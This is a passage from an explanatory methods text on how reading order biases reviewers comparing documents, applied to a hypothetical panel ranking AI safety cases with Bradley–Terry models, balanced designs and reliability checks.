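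Contrast is more likely to mislead reviewers when they read other documents between the two they are comparing. Wang and Pananjady showed 50 workers the smallest of five circles, then the three largest, then the second smallest. The last circle was larger than the first, but it followed three bigger ones. The workers then had to say from memory whether the first or last circle was better, meaning larger. Only 25 answered correctly, and 16 of those 25 had given the circles marks that did not match their answer. Another 50 workers saw the same sequence with the first and last circles swapped, so that contrast favored the correct answer, and 47 of them got both the marks and the memory question right.

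A formula from the same paper shows how such reversals happen even if the marker makes no mistakes. Each item's mark is its rank among the items so far, counting from the smallest, divided by the number of items so far plus one. The first circle ranks 1 out of 1, so its mark is 1/2. The last circle ranks 2 out of 5, so its mark is 2/6, or 1/3, even though it is larger than the first. The formula never puts two consecutive items in the wrong order.

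This is a reason for caution about the packs of four in the 56-hour pack plan. If reviewer 1 reads A, B, C and D in that order, and B and C are both excellent, D may seem poor by comparison even if it is slightly better than A. Unlike the workers in the circle experiment, reviewers can keep notes, reopen A and rank all four cases at the end, so the effect may be much smaller. Still, a reviewer who writes "weak" next to D straight after reading C may later rely on that note.

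Reading one pair can also change what a reviewer looks for in the next, and pairing can't cancel that change. Suppose a reviewer first compares E with G, and G has an excellent section on stolen passwords. In the next pair, A covers stolen passwords briefly, while B leaves them out but has better evidence on monitoring. The reviewer might have chosen B before reading G, but may now think the omission matters more and choose A. Another reviewer who judges the same pairs in the opposite order may choose B. This carry-over is an inference from how people read, not a finding from these experiments, but it seems likely on a panel whose members have seen few safety cases.

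### Weighing evidence one piece at a time

The order of evidence within a single safety case can also affect a reader's conclusions. The best-known account of this effect is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in full in 1992. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that, in this model, people start from their current belief and adjust it after each new piece of evidence. The stronger the belief, the more a given piece of contrary evidence lowers it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) add in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that supporting evidence raises a strong belief less than a weak one.

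In a simplified example with invented numbers, a reader starts out 50% confident that the coding agent is safe enough. One test result supports the claim and closes 40% of the gap between the reader's current confidence and 100%. Another result counts against the claim and removes 40% of the reader's current confidence. If the good result comes first, confidence rises to 70% and then falls to 42%. If the bad result comes first, confidence falls to 30% and then rises to 58%. The evidence is the same, but the reader ends up 16 percentage points more confident when the good result comes last.

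In this version, the reader's final belief differs between the two orders by the product of the two fractions, here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, whatever the reader believed at the start. Stronger conflicting evidence therefore produces a larger recency effect. If both results support the claim, order makes no difference. For example, results that close 40% and 20% of the remaining gap to 100% take the reader from 50% to 76% in either order.

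Experiments support the main predictions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports significant recency effects when pieces of evidence conflicted, and larger effects when the pieces were further apart in perceived value. The effects persisted even after participants were trained to help them understand the task. Accounting researchers adopted the model because auditors also collect evidence piece by piece and revise their view of a company's accounts as they go. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) is an early example.

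Experience does not seem to prevent order effects. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts tested how tax professionals changed their minds about ambiguous tax questions. The order of the information affected only the experienced professionals, and the client's preference affected only the inexperienced ones. An experienced safety auditor may likewise resist pressure from the developer but still give too much weight to whatever they read last.

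Teams could exploit the recency effect by putting bad results early and their best evidence last. The shared template that helps hide authorship would also limit this if it fixes the section order.

The model can also be applied to the comparison itself, although the experiments did not test this. When a reviewer compares A with B, good evidence in A may strengthen the belief that A is the better case, and good evidence in B may weaken it. The two cases then act as conflicting evidence, for which the model predicts a recency effect, so the case read second should gain. This prediction assumes that reviewers revise their opinion as they read, but some may suspend judgement until they have finished both cases.

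### Delay between reading and choosing

Early research on persuasion resembled the panel's task because participants often read two opposed documents. In 1925, Frederick Lund gave students two documents on opposite sides of a controversial issue, one after the other. The one they read first had more influence, whichever side it took. In 1950, another researcher reported the opposite. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale later studied the question at length, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies in this field found that the first message had more influence, others found that the last did, and some found neither effect.

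Miller and Campbell (1959) showed that delay could explain some of the conflict. As LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes, they edited the transcripts of a court case about a defective vaporizer so that each side's material was in one block. Participants who received the two blocks back to back and gave their opinion a week later tended to favour the side presented first. Those who had a week between the blocks and gave their opinion right after the second tended to favour the side presented last.

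The pattern is useful to a panel even if its cause is uncertain. The obvious explanation is forgetting. After a week between the blocks, the first has faded and the second is fresh, but when both are a week old, the second loses that advantage. However, Miller and Campbell also tested how much the participants remembered, and this did not account for their change of opinion. The participants might, for instance, have forgotten the details of the first block but kept the impression it made.

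Choices might also depend on whether people judge each item as they go or wait until the end. Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, notes that juries who give their scores only after the last performance may find that the task burdens their memory. One would expect them to favor later performances more than juries who score each performance right after it. CBS News reported that juries who viewed all the performances before scoring did tend to rate later performers higher, but that figure skating competitions showed a similar effect. In skating, contestants with better scores in the first round also perform later in the second, which makes it harder to separate the effect of skill from that of position.

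Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First* gives two possible reasons why late contestants have an advantage. They may perform better because they follow others, or judges may mainly notice what is unique about each new contestant. A safety case does not improve because a reviewer has read another one first, so only the second explanation could apply to a panel. If it does, an original test would impress the reviewer more in the second case than in the first. An unusual fault would presumably also count more against the second case.

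### Why the results conflict

Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. When markers bunch their early marks together, strong early items get lower marks than they otherwise would, and weak ones get higher marks. These changes can cancel out, so a study that checks only whether later items get higher marks on average may find no effect. A study of paired choices can also miss the bunching, because a cautious marker may still know which of two items is better.

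The tasks also differ in how much people have to remember. Someone choosing between two short answers on one page can reread both in a minute. Eight answers are harder to keep track of, and in the experiment by Burghardt and colleagues the advantage moved from the last answer to the early ones. In a trial with a week between the two sides, readers can't easily return to the first side, and the second side gains an advantage.

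Expertise probably reduces some position effects but not others. Wang and Pananjady expect order to affect experts' marks less, because experts already know roughly how good the items in a series tend to be. The tax study suggests that this knowledge does not help people weigh conflicting evidence neutrally. Few reviewers have read enough AI safety cases to know their usual range of quality, so a panel can't count on expertise to reduce even the effect on marks.

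### Two 100-page cases on different days

The invented panel needs one hour per case, but real cases can be much longer. At three minutes per page, a 100-page case takes five hours to read, and a reviewer would probably read two of them on different days. None of these experiments used documents that long, so predictions about a panel reading such cases are inferences.

If a reviewer reads A on Monday and B on Tuesday, then chooses on Tuesday evening, the order is more likely to favor B, because B is fresher in memory. The effect should be weaker than in Miller and Campbell's experiment, because the two readings are a day apart rather than a week. If the reviewer waits until the following week to choose, B's advantage should shrink, and the order may even favor A.

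Good notes would make the reviewer less reliant on memory, but the reviewer writes the notes on A before knowing what B contains. Suppose both cases explain how the company would shut the agent down in an emergency. The reviewer may take this for granted on Monday and write nothing about it. On Tuesday, the reviewer may notice a clear account in B and give B credit for something that A also has. The notes can also favour A by making omissions in B easier to notice. The reviewer can check B against every hazard in the notes on A, but would have to reopen A to check it against the hazards in B.

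Since these influences work in opposite directions, the panel should expect some position effect but shouldn't be confident that it favours the second case. An advantage of 0.13 log-odds for the second case, as in HelpSteer2, would distort the results only slightly. If safety case A were 1 log-odds better than B, it would win 76% of the time when read second and 70% when read first. If long documents raised the advantage to 0.5 log-odds, a figure chosen only for illustration, A would win 82% of the time when read second and 62% when read first.

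An effect of that size could distort the ranking if the reading order is uneven. In the 56-hour plan with 28 separate pairs, each case appears in seven judgements. If reviewers read B second in all seven, B's score would be about 0.5 too high compared with the others, which is half of A's real lead. The standard error of a score difference in that plan is 1.00, so nobody could detect the distortion from the scores alone.

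## Assigning and swapping the reading order

The organisers can randomise the reading order, have equal numbers of reviewers start with each document, ask the same reviewer to judge the pair in both orders, or let reviewers move back and forth between the documents. Adding the position effect to the Bradley–Terry model makes these remedies easier to compare.

### The position term

The problem is older than the model. Bush, Street and Burgess, in *Optimal Designs for Stated Choice Experiments that Incorporate Position Effects*, credit Fechner with raising it as early as 1860. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model by multiplying each item's strength by a factor that depends on its position. On the log-odds scale, multiplying becomes adding, as *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) explains, so the model needs only one extra number, d:

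log-odds that the first document wins = q_first − q_second + d

A positive d favours the document read first, and a negative d the one read second. Statisticians use the same term to model home advantage in sport. Standard software can fit it, including the package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025).

Suppose safety case E is 0.2 log-odds better than F, and d is −0.4.

| Reading order | Log-odds that E wins | Chance that E wins |
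|---|---|---|
| E first | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 | 45.0% |
| E second | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 | 64.6% |
| Half of the reviewers in each order | – | 54.8% |
| No position effect | 0.2 | 55.0% |

If every reviewer reads E first, E loses most of its comparisons with F even though E is the better case. A model without the position term would then place E about 0.2 below F, and more judgements in the same order would only make the panel more confident in the wrong answer. If every reviewer reads E second, the same model would place E 0.6 above F, three times its real lead.

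Using both orders equally brings the average to 54.8%, or a lead of 0.19. This lead is slightly below the true value of 0.2 because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities flattens away from the middle. A model with the position term d removes this error. Half the sum of the two log-odds, (−0.2 + 0.6)/2, gives the true lead, and half their difference, (−0.2 − 0.6)/2, gives d.

The term helps only if the reading order varies. If reviewers in the two-group plan always start with a case from the same group, no calculation can separate d from a real difference between the groups.

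*Multi-Attribute Probabilistic Choice Models* (Wickelmaier, 2009) fitted the position term to choices by 39 listeners. They heard eight versions of the same music, from mono to five-channel surround, in all 28 pairs, and chose the more enveloping version in each. About half heard each pair in one order and the rest in the other. The second sound had an advantage equivalent to a d of −0.30, so it would be chosen 57.5% of the time over an equally enveloping first sound. In one pair, none of the 19 listeners who heard the stereo version first chose it, but nine of the 20 who heard it second did.

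The choices did not fit a single scale well, apparently because listeners judged sounds differently when instruments seemed to come from behind them. When Wickelmaier allowed for this, the position effect hardly changed. But the effect varied with the quality listeners were judging. The second sound had the advantage for seven of the nine qualities, the first had it for distance, and order made no difference for brightness. A safety panel therefore can't take its d from another study, especially one that used musical excerpts.

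The model also assumes that d is the same for every pair, but it might be larger when two cases are close or when one is much harder to read. Statisticians are working on more flexible models, such as those in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025), but eight reviewers would produce far too few judgements to fit several position terms reliably.

### Four remedies

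Flipping a coin before each judgement, as in the *ProReviewer* experiment, takes almost no effort and favours no document in the long run, but 64 judgements are too few to ensure a balanced order. In the two-group plan, four reviewers judge each of 16 pairs. The chance that all four read the same case first is one in eight, so this will happen to about two of the pairs. Each case appears in 16 judgements, and there is a 21% chance that it will be in the same position in at least 11 of them. With a d of −0.4, a case read first 11 times and second five times would score about 0.15 too low compared with its opponents.

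The organisers can avoid such accidents by having two reviewers start with E and two with F. The reviewers read no more than they would if coin flips set the order. This balances the position effect but not the reviewers' tastes. If both reviewers who start with E distrust its kind of argument, the result for that pair will look like a position effect. Over 16 pairs and eight reviewers, these coincidences should partly cancel out.

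Having the same reviewer judge the pair in both orders keeps the reviewer's taste the same, but the first reading can affect the second judgement. Suppose a reviewer reads E and then F on Monday, chooses F, and reads F and then E on Thursday. On Monday they started E without knowing what F contained, so E set the standard for F. By Thursday they already know both cases, so F can't set the standard for E in the same way. They probably also remember their choice and the reasons they wrote down, and may not want to contradict themselves. If they choose F again, the organisers can't tell whether order made no difference or the reviewer repeated Monday's answer.

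A longer wait between judgements would help the reviewer forget the details, but not that one case had a fatal gap on page 20. It would also delay the deployment decision. Repeated judgements are more useful for checking whether a reviewer is consistent, and a few pairs are enough for that.

Letting reviewers move freely between the documents helps with forgetting. After reading F, a reviewer can reopen E and check whether it also explains how to shut the agent down. But the reviewer has still read one case first, and will only look up what occurs to them. Some will go back for half an hour and others not at all. The organisers could reduce this variation by requiring everyone to return to the first case before choosing and check it against the strongest section of the second. If the cases share a template, reviewers could also read them section by section, starting with E's scope and then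 F's, and reading F first for the next section. This shortens the time between matching sections but breaks up any argument that runs through the whole document. Nobody seems to have tested either procedure with documents of this length.

| Remedy | Extra reading on top of 128 hours | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | Any advantage that the organisers' habits would give one case | Chance imbalances |
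| Equal numbers of reviewers in each order | None | Nearly all of the average position effect | Differences in taste between the reviewers in each order |
| Both orders, same reviewer | 128 hours | Most of the position effect, with the reviewer's taste held constant | Memory of the first choice |
| Free movement | 32 hours, at half an hour per judgement | Some of the forgetting | The first case's influence on how the reviewer reads the second |

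The invented panel would do best to use each order equally often and let readers move freely between the two documents. Bush and colleagues cite the statistician David's advice that balancing the order seems to be enough unless position effects are large or interesting in themselves. A safety panel has no special interest in the size of these effects, but it can't be sure they are small, so it should record the reading order for every judgement. An analyst can then add the position term later.

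### Assigning the 64 judgements

The organisers can divide the 16 pairs of the two-group plan into four sets, each of which includes every case once:

- **Set 1:** A–B, C–D, E–F, G–H
- **Set 2:** A–D, C–F, E–H, G–B
- **Set 3:** A–F, C–H, E–B, G–D
- **Set 4:** A–H, C–B, E–D, G–F

Each reviewer judges two sets, making eight judgements in total. They start with the case from A, C, E and G in one set, and with the case from B, D, F and H in the other.

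| Reviewer | Starts with A, C, E or G | Starts with B, D, F or H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set 1 | Set 2 |
| 2 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
| 3 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
| 4 | Set 4 | Set 1 |
| 5 | Set 1 | Set 3 |
| 6 | Set 2 | Set 4 |
| 7 | Set 3 | Set 1 |
| 8 | Set 4 | Set 2 |

Four reviewers judge each pair, two in each order. For example, reviewers 1 and 5 read E before F, and reviewers 4 and 7 read F before E. Each reviewer also reads every case once first and once second, so a reviewer who always favours the second document gives no case an overall advantage.

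Under this plan, each reviewer reads every case twice, each time paired with a different case. Reviewers therefore can't repeat an earlier choice between the same two cases, but they may still remember what they thought of each one.

The organisers should shuffle the eight pairs separately for each reviewer. Otherwise everyone might judge the pairs in the first column while fresh and those in the second column while tired. Shuffling also makes it less likely that one excellent case always comes just before the same pair. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (1997) reviews more elaborate schedules from tournament design, which arrange home and away games and even out these carry-over effects.

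Balancing the order is slightly harder if the panel ranks packs of four. Bush and colleagues extend the position term to sets of any size by giving each position its own effect. In the 14-pack plan, every case appears in seven packs, so the organisers can put it in each of the four positions once or twice. If four reviewers rank the same pack, a design from animal feeding trials gives better balance. With the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, every case appears once in each position and immediately follows each of the others once.

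### One judgement per pair

A panel that can judge each of the 16 pairs only once can still balance the order across documents. Each case appears in four pairs, so it can come first in two and second in the other two.

| Reviewer | One pair, in reading order | Other pair, in reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, then B | D, then G |
| 2 | C, then D | F, then A |
| 3 | E, then F | H, then C |
| 4 | G, then H | B, then E |
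| 5 | A, then D | F, then G |
| 6 | C, then F | H, then A |
| 7 | E, then H | B, then C |
| 8 | G, then B | D, then E |

Each reviewer reads four different cases, so all 16 judgements are based on a fresh reading of both cases, and the panel needs only 32 hours. Half of the reviewers should start with the pair in the second column. If the organisers instead flipped a coin to set the order within each pair, each case would have a one-in-eight chance of being in the same position all four times, and on average this would happen to one of the eight cases.

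The balance works because each case's gains and losses nearly cancel. With a d of −0.4, a case's chance of winning falls by about ten percentage points when a reviewer reads it before an equally good opponent, and rises by about ten when they read it second. Reviewers read A first in two of its four judgements and second in the other two, so the effects offset each other. Bush and colleagues prove a general version of this for experiments in which people choose between products with several features. If every level of each feature appears equally often in each position, researchers can estimate the effects of the features separately from the effect of position.

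The proof assumes that all the options are equally good. If A is read first against two close rivals and second against two hopeless cases, being read first hurts it more than being read second helps it, because a hopeless case will nearly always lose anyway. Adding the position term corrects for part of this. The organisers can't arrange the order to avoid the problem, since they don't know in advance which cases are hopeless.

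Perfect balance isn't always possible. In the 56-hour plan with 28 separate pairs, each case appears in seven judgements, so it can't be first and second equally often. At best, the organisers can put four cases first four times and the other four first three times. With a d of −0.4, this shifts the two groups of cases by only about 0.1 relative to each other, a tenth of that plan's standard error. Wickelmaier's software manual, *Elimination-by-Aspects Models*, describes a remedy for larger panels. The software makes two lists of the same pairs in opposite orders, and the researcher gives each list to half of the participants.

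Balancing the order does not make a small number of judgements more precise. With one judgement per pair, the typical standard error of a score difference is 1.36, compared with 0.68 for the full 64 judgements.

### What a small panel can detect

A small panel can't rely on checking for an order effect afterwards and correcting the scores only if it finds one. If position has no effect and the orders are balanced, the case read first should win about half of the 64 judgements, with a standard error of 6.25 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, the split has to reach about 62% to 38% before the panel can rule out chance, which corresponds to a d of about 0.5 in either direction.

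With 64 judgements, the panel would detect a true d of −0.4 only a little more than a third of the time, although an effect of that size is enough to reverse the result between E and F. On average, the case read first would win about 26 of the 64 judgements, which gives an estimated d of −0.38 with a 95% interval from about −0.88 to 0.12. Because the interval includes zero, the panel might report that it found no significant position effect.

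Expert panels can't realistically make enough judgements to detect smaller effects. In HelpSteer2, the second answer was ahead 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. If a panel's choices differed by the same amount, 52.55% to 47.45%, the split would be significant only after about 1,500 judgements, or 3,000 hours at two hours each. Even then, random variation would push the observed split below the significance threshold half of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the panel would need about 3,000 judgements. Wickelmaier could detect a d of −0.30 because the 39 listeners made 1,092 choices about envelopment.

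The panel should therefore balance the order from the start and not treat a non-significant result as evidence that order didn't matter. It can also combine its own estimate with earlier knowledge. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* describes a model in which the analyst states beforehand how large d is likely to be, separately from any assumption about the scores. This statement is called a prior. If the analyst expects d to be around zero, give or take 0.3, and the estimate from the 64 judgements is −0.5, the combined estimate is about −0.3. If nobody has measured the effect for safety cases, the prior is a guess, so the analyst should try several.

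### Choices that reverse

When a panel has pairs judged in both orders, some winners will change. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set out a rule for handling this in *What Proves You Wrong*, a study of AI-written research proposals. Four AI models each wrote one proposal for each of 200 small sets of papers, which made 1,200 pairs. A language model judged every pair in both orders, with ties allowed, and the researchers combined the two verdicts on each pair into one result. The same proposal won both times in 950 pairs. The researchers called the other 250 order-sensitive because the winner changed or at least one verdict was a tie.

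They ranked the four models using only the 950 stable pairs and separately reported the 250 pairs whose verdict changed with the reading order. They argue that averaging the two verdicts would hide that the judge could not settle the comparison. That is a good reason to report the reversals, but leaving them out of the scores exaggerates the gaps between models because it discards evidence that two models are close. Reversals were much more common between models of similar quality, occurring in 72 of the 200 pairs between the top two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 16 of the 200 between the top and bottom models.

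| Treatment of the 72 order-sensitive pairs | GPT-5.2 wins | Claude Sonnet 4.6 wins | GPT-5.2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 90 | 38 | 70% |
| Count each as half a win for both | 126 | 74 | 63% |
| Give all of them to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 110 | 45% |

Wang and colleagues ran the second and third versions as checks. Counting all 250 pairs as ties left the order of the four models unchanged. When each pair was counted as a win for the lower-ranked model, the top two models switched places, as did the bottom two, but both of the top models stayed ahead of both of the bottom ones.

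When the same reviewer reverses a choice, a safety panel should count it as half a win for each case in its main ranking. It should then repeat the calculation with every reversed pair given to the lower-ranked case. If A still comes first, its lead does not depend on how the panel treats reversals. The organisers should settle these rules before they see any choices, because afterwards someone with a favourite could pick the rule that helps it. They should also publish the reasons the reviewer gave each time. If a reviewer chose E on Monday for its monitoring evidence and F on Thursday for its clearer scope, the developer learns that the choice depends on how the reviewer weighs monitoring evidence against clarity of scope.

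In the plan with 64 judgements, different people read each pair in each order, so a change of winner may come from the reviewers rather than the reading order. Suppose F wins both times when E comes first, and E wins both times when F comes first. The case read second has won all four judgements, but this is only weak evidence of a position effect. If the two cases are equally good and order has no effect, there is still a one-in-eight chance that the same position wins all four, so a panel judging 16 such pairs could easily see this twice. Analysts should report the wins in each order for every pair, keep all four judgements in the model, and estimate the position effect only across the whole panel.

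The organisers also need to check that reviewers followed the assigned order. Wang and colleagues found that 65 of their reversed comparisons had not actually swapped the two proposals, and reran them before the analysis. On a human panel, someone may open the wrong file first or look ahead. Releasing the second case only after the reviewer has finished the first would prevent this, and the reviewer could then move freely between them.

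### Two orders of one pair are not two cases

The usual way of fitting the Bradley–Terry model assumes that comparisons are independent, as *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes. A reviewer who judges E against F twice breaks that assumption. Wang and colleagues therefore counted their study as 1,200 pairs, not 2,400 judgements, and warned that counting each order separately would double the apparent sample size.

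Suppose the panel makes 64 judgements, with two reviewers per pair who each judge the pair in both orders. If a reviewer's two choices have a correlation of 0.8, they provide as much information as 1.1 independent choices. The 64 judgements are then equivalent to about 36 independent ones, and the typical standard error of a score difference is about 0.91. Software that treats all 64 as independent would still report 0.68. Using four different reviewers per pair would bring the actual standard error closer to 0.68 with the same amount of reading.

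Using different reviewers doesn't make the judgements fully independent, because each reviewer also judges seven other pairs. Tsai and Böckenholt (2006), in *Modelling intransitive preferences*, consider independence between one person's paired judgements a strong assumption that real data are likely to violate. Judgements can also be dependent because pairs share documents. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six pairs from one set of papers shared four proposals. Resampling whole sets of papers instead of single pairs to account for this made the confidence intervals 11–27% wider but didn't change the ranking. Cattelan's review, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, covers models that represent such dependence directly. Eight reviewers provide little data to fit these models, so the analyst should at least record who made each judgement and combine one reviewer's two verdicts on a pair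 into a single result.

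## Computing the ranking and testing whether to trust it

When the reviewers finish, the analyst has a table in which each row records one judgement, with the two cases, the case the reviewer read first, the reviewer's name and the winner. Software can turn this table into scores within a second. It will usually produce a full ranking even if the judgements are too few or too contradictory to support one, so the analyst has to test the result before anyone uses it.

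### Fitting scores step by step

Suppose eight reviewers compare three evaluation reports, K, L and M, in all three pairs. K beats L by 6 to 2, K beats M by 7 to 1, and L beats M by 5 to 3. K has 13 wins, L has 7 and M has 4.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, give the condition that the best-fitting scores must meet. Each document's actual number of wins must equal the number that the Bradley–Terry model expects. For K, this means:

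13 = 8 × P(K beats L) + 8 × P(K beats M)

One way to find such scores is to start with all three at zero. Each report is then expected to win 8 of its 16 comparisons, but K won 13, so its score is too low. The computer takes exp(score) for each report and multiplies it by actual wins divided by expected wins. For K, that gives 1 × 13/8 = 1.63. The computer then takes the natural log of each result to get new scores, shifts them so that they average zero, works out the new expected wins and repeats.

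| Round | Score of K | Score of L | Score of M | Expected wins (K, L, M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.02 | −0.58 | 11.3, 7.9, 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.79 | −0.09 | −0.71 | 12.2, 7.6, 4.3 |
| Final | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.79 | 13.0, 7.0, 4.0 |

The scores settle after about ten rounds. K's lead over L is 1.20 with a standard error of 0.70, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.6. Because that interval includes zero, even a 6–2 result with some indirect evidence from M does not establish that K is better than L.

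Suppose the 64 judgements of the two-group plan produce these scores for the eight safety cases: A 0.8, C 0.5, E 0.4, F 0.2, G 0.1, B −0.2, D −0.7 and H −1.1.

### Ties, reading order and differences between reviewers

If reviewers marked two of K's six wins over L as close and the analyst counts these as ties, K gets five wins and L gets three. K's lead then falls from 1.20 to 0.76, so a few close choices can matter a lot in a small panel.

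Analysts can also model a tie as a third outcome. A win for document i has weight exp(q_i), a win for document j has weight exp(q_j), and a tie has weight t times the square root of the product of those two weights. The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. With t = 0.5, two equally good documents tie 20% of the time, and documents 2 log-odds apart tie 14% of the time. A tie is therefore evidence that two documents are similar in quality. Kinnear and colleagues included only studies that forced a choice, so their findings on reliability don't show how ties would affect it.

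The position term d adds one more condition to the fit, which is that documents read first must win as often as the model predicts. The analyst should fit the scores with and without d. If the reading order was balanced, the two sets of scores should be almost the same, and a large difference suggests an error in the records.

Differences in severity cancel out, but reviewers also differ in how closely their choices follow the panel's overall view of quality. To account for this, a model can multiply the score difference by a separate factor for each reviewer. If one case is 1 log-odds better than another, a reviewer with a factor of 1 chooses it 73% of the time and a reviewer with a factor of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. But with scores like the panel's, over eight judgements these two reviewers would typically differ by less than one choice, so the panel can't estimate the factors.

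It is more practical to refit the scores eight times, leaving out a different reviewer each time. If A loses first place without reviewer 3, its lead depends on that one person. The analyst can also refit the scores a thousand times, each time using eight reviewers drawn at random with repeats allowed. Each draw keeps or drops all of a reviewer's judgements together, so the spread of the results reflects the dependence between one person's choices. This second check is rough because there are only eight reviewers to draw from.

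### When no finite score fits

If A wins every comparison, its expected wins can equal its actual wins only if its score is infinite. This can easily happen in a small panel. With the scores above, A has a 34% chance of winning all four of its comparisons in the plan with one judgement per pair, and about a 1% chance of winning all 16 in the full plan.

The usual repair is to alter the data slightly. Hamilton and Tawn compare four ways of doing this:

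- The software behind No More Marking's platform moves each document's wins a little towards half of its comparisons. By default, a document that won all four counts as having won 3.7.
- A second method pretends that every document beat every other a small extra number of times.
- A third adds an imaginary document of average quality, which each real document beats and loses to equally often.
- Firth's method, from general statistics, makes larger adjustments where single comparisons have more influence on the fit.

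All four give finite scores, but the size of those scores depends on the adjustment. If A's opponents all score zero, adjusting A's wins to 3.7 out of four gives it a score of ln(3.7/0.3), or 2.5. A smaller adjustment, to 3.9 wins, gives it a score of ln(3.9/0.1), or 3.7. The panel can report that nobody preferred another case to A, but it shouldn't give much weight to the exact gap between A's score and the others.

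Hamilton and Tawn simulated 1,000 assessments of 100 documents for each combination of three patterns of document quality and two ways of choosing pairs. With random pairs, all four methods greatly reduced the error from having few comparisons. With Swiss-style pairs, only the method that adds extra wins against every other document worked well. So for a fixed plan like the panel's, the analyst's choice of method should matter less than stating which one was used.

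Repairs can also hide a missing link between groups of cases. If the panel never compares A, B, E and F with the other four cases, a repair that adds an imaginary average document still links the two groups by assuming that both are about average, and the software prints one ranking of all eight. The analyst should check the links before using any repair. If one is missing, the only real remedy is to have reviewers judge some pairs with one case from each group.

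### Two measures of reliability

The most common measure is scale separation reliability (SSR). It estimates how much of the variation in the scores reflects real differences between the documents:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD² is the variance of the scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. The panel's scores have a variance of 0.406. Each score has a standard error of about 0.45 relative to the average of the eight scores, which makes MSE 0.203. The SSR is therefore 0.50, so about half of the variation in the scores is noise.

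This figure depends on the documents as well as the reviewers. If H scored 2 log-odds lower and the standard errors stayed the same, the SSR would rise to 0.87, although the panel would be no better at telling A from C. A developer could therefore get a high SSR by including one very weak case. Eight equally good cases would produce an SSR near zero, however carefully the reviewers read them.

Split-halves reliability (SHR) tests agreement more directly. The analyst splits the reviewers into two random groups, fits separate scores for each group, and calculates the correlation r between the two sets. Kinnear and colleagues repeat the split 100 times and take the median. Because each group has only half the judgements, the result is too low for the whole panel. They also tried a standard correction:

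corrected SHR = 2r / (1 + r)

For example, the correction raises a correlation of 0.60 to 0.75. It was designed for tests made up of separate questions, so experience rather than theory supports using it here.

There are only 35 ways to split eight reviewers into two groups of four, so the analyst can try them all. In the plan with one judgement per pair, some splits don't work. For example, reviewers 1 to 4 never compare any of A, B, E and F with any of C, D, G and H, so their judgements can't put the two sets on one scale.

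Across all 101 sessions, the median SSR was 0.91 and the median uncorrected SHR was 0.79. Kinnear and colleagues recommend aiming for an SSR of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. In 35 sessions, the judgments from half of the assessors gave an SSR above 0.8 on their own, and in 32 of these, the resulting scores correlated above 0.7 with those from the other half.

*Scale Separation Reliability* (Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues, 2017) tested the same relationship in 27 sets of judgements and concluded that SSR is a good guide to agreement between groups of assessors. However, its results allow for differences of up to about 0.3 in a single exercise, enough to separate a good panel from a poor one. In one set, close in size to the invented panel's, a jury of five compared six project proposals in 60 judgements and had an SSR of 0.71. The invented panel's SSR is lower because its cases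 are so close in quality.

### When reliability looks too high

The two measures can differ widely. The nine novices in Kinnear and colleagues' data had an SSR of 0.76, which many researchers would accept, but an SHR of only 0.26, or 0.41 after correction. The SSR relies on standard errors calculated as if every judgement were independent, and these are too small if reviewers hold different but stable views of quality.

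*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, by Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, lists such disagreement as one situation in which SSR can overstate reliability. SSR may also overstate it when the variance of the documents' true scores is below 1. Both situations could arise with a safety panel, and the estimated true variance in the invented example is only about 0.2. In one of the paper's simulations, 30 documents were all equally good, so the true reliability was zero, but the SSR remained too high until each document had appeared in about 25 comparisons. The smallest simulated set had 20 documents, so the effect on a set of eight is uncertain.

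The best-documented cause of inflation is adaptive pairing. Suppose the eight cases are equally good and reviewers decide every comparison by flipping a coin. After three Swiss-style rounds, one case will always have won three times and another will always have lost three times. The unbeaten case's last opponent had also won its first two comparisons by luck, but the model rates it as strong and raises the winner's score further. *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (De Vrindt, Van den Noortgate and Debeer, 2022) explains that adaptive pairing stretches the scale in this way and lowers the standard errors. Both changes raise the SSR.

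Adaptive pairing can severely inflate the SSR. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, found that it could produce an SSR above 0.8 from random data. According to De Vrindt and colleagues, Bramley's simulations also showed that an assessment with a true reliability of 0.70 could be expected to have a reported reliability of 0.95.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, then tested this on 150 real essays, the same set that Benton and Gallacher later reanalysed. Separate sets of examiners did the adaptive and random exercises. The adaptive exercise had an SSR of 0.97. When examiners compared every essay in a subset with every other, the SSR was 0.82 (0.84 in the final published figures). Random pairing gave an SSR of 0.70 (finally published as 0.72), but its scores correlated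 slightly more strongly with the principal examiner's marks than the adaptive scores did.

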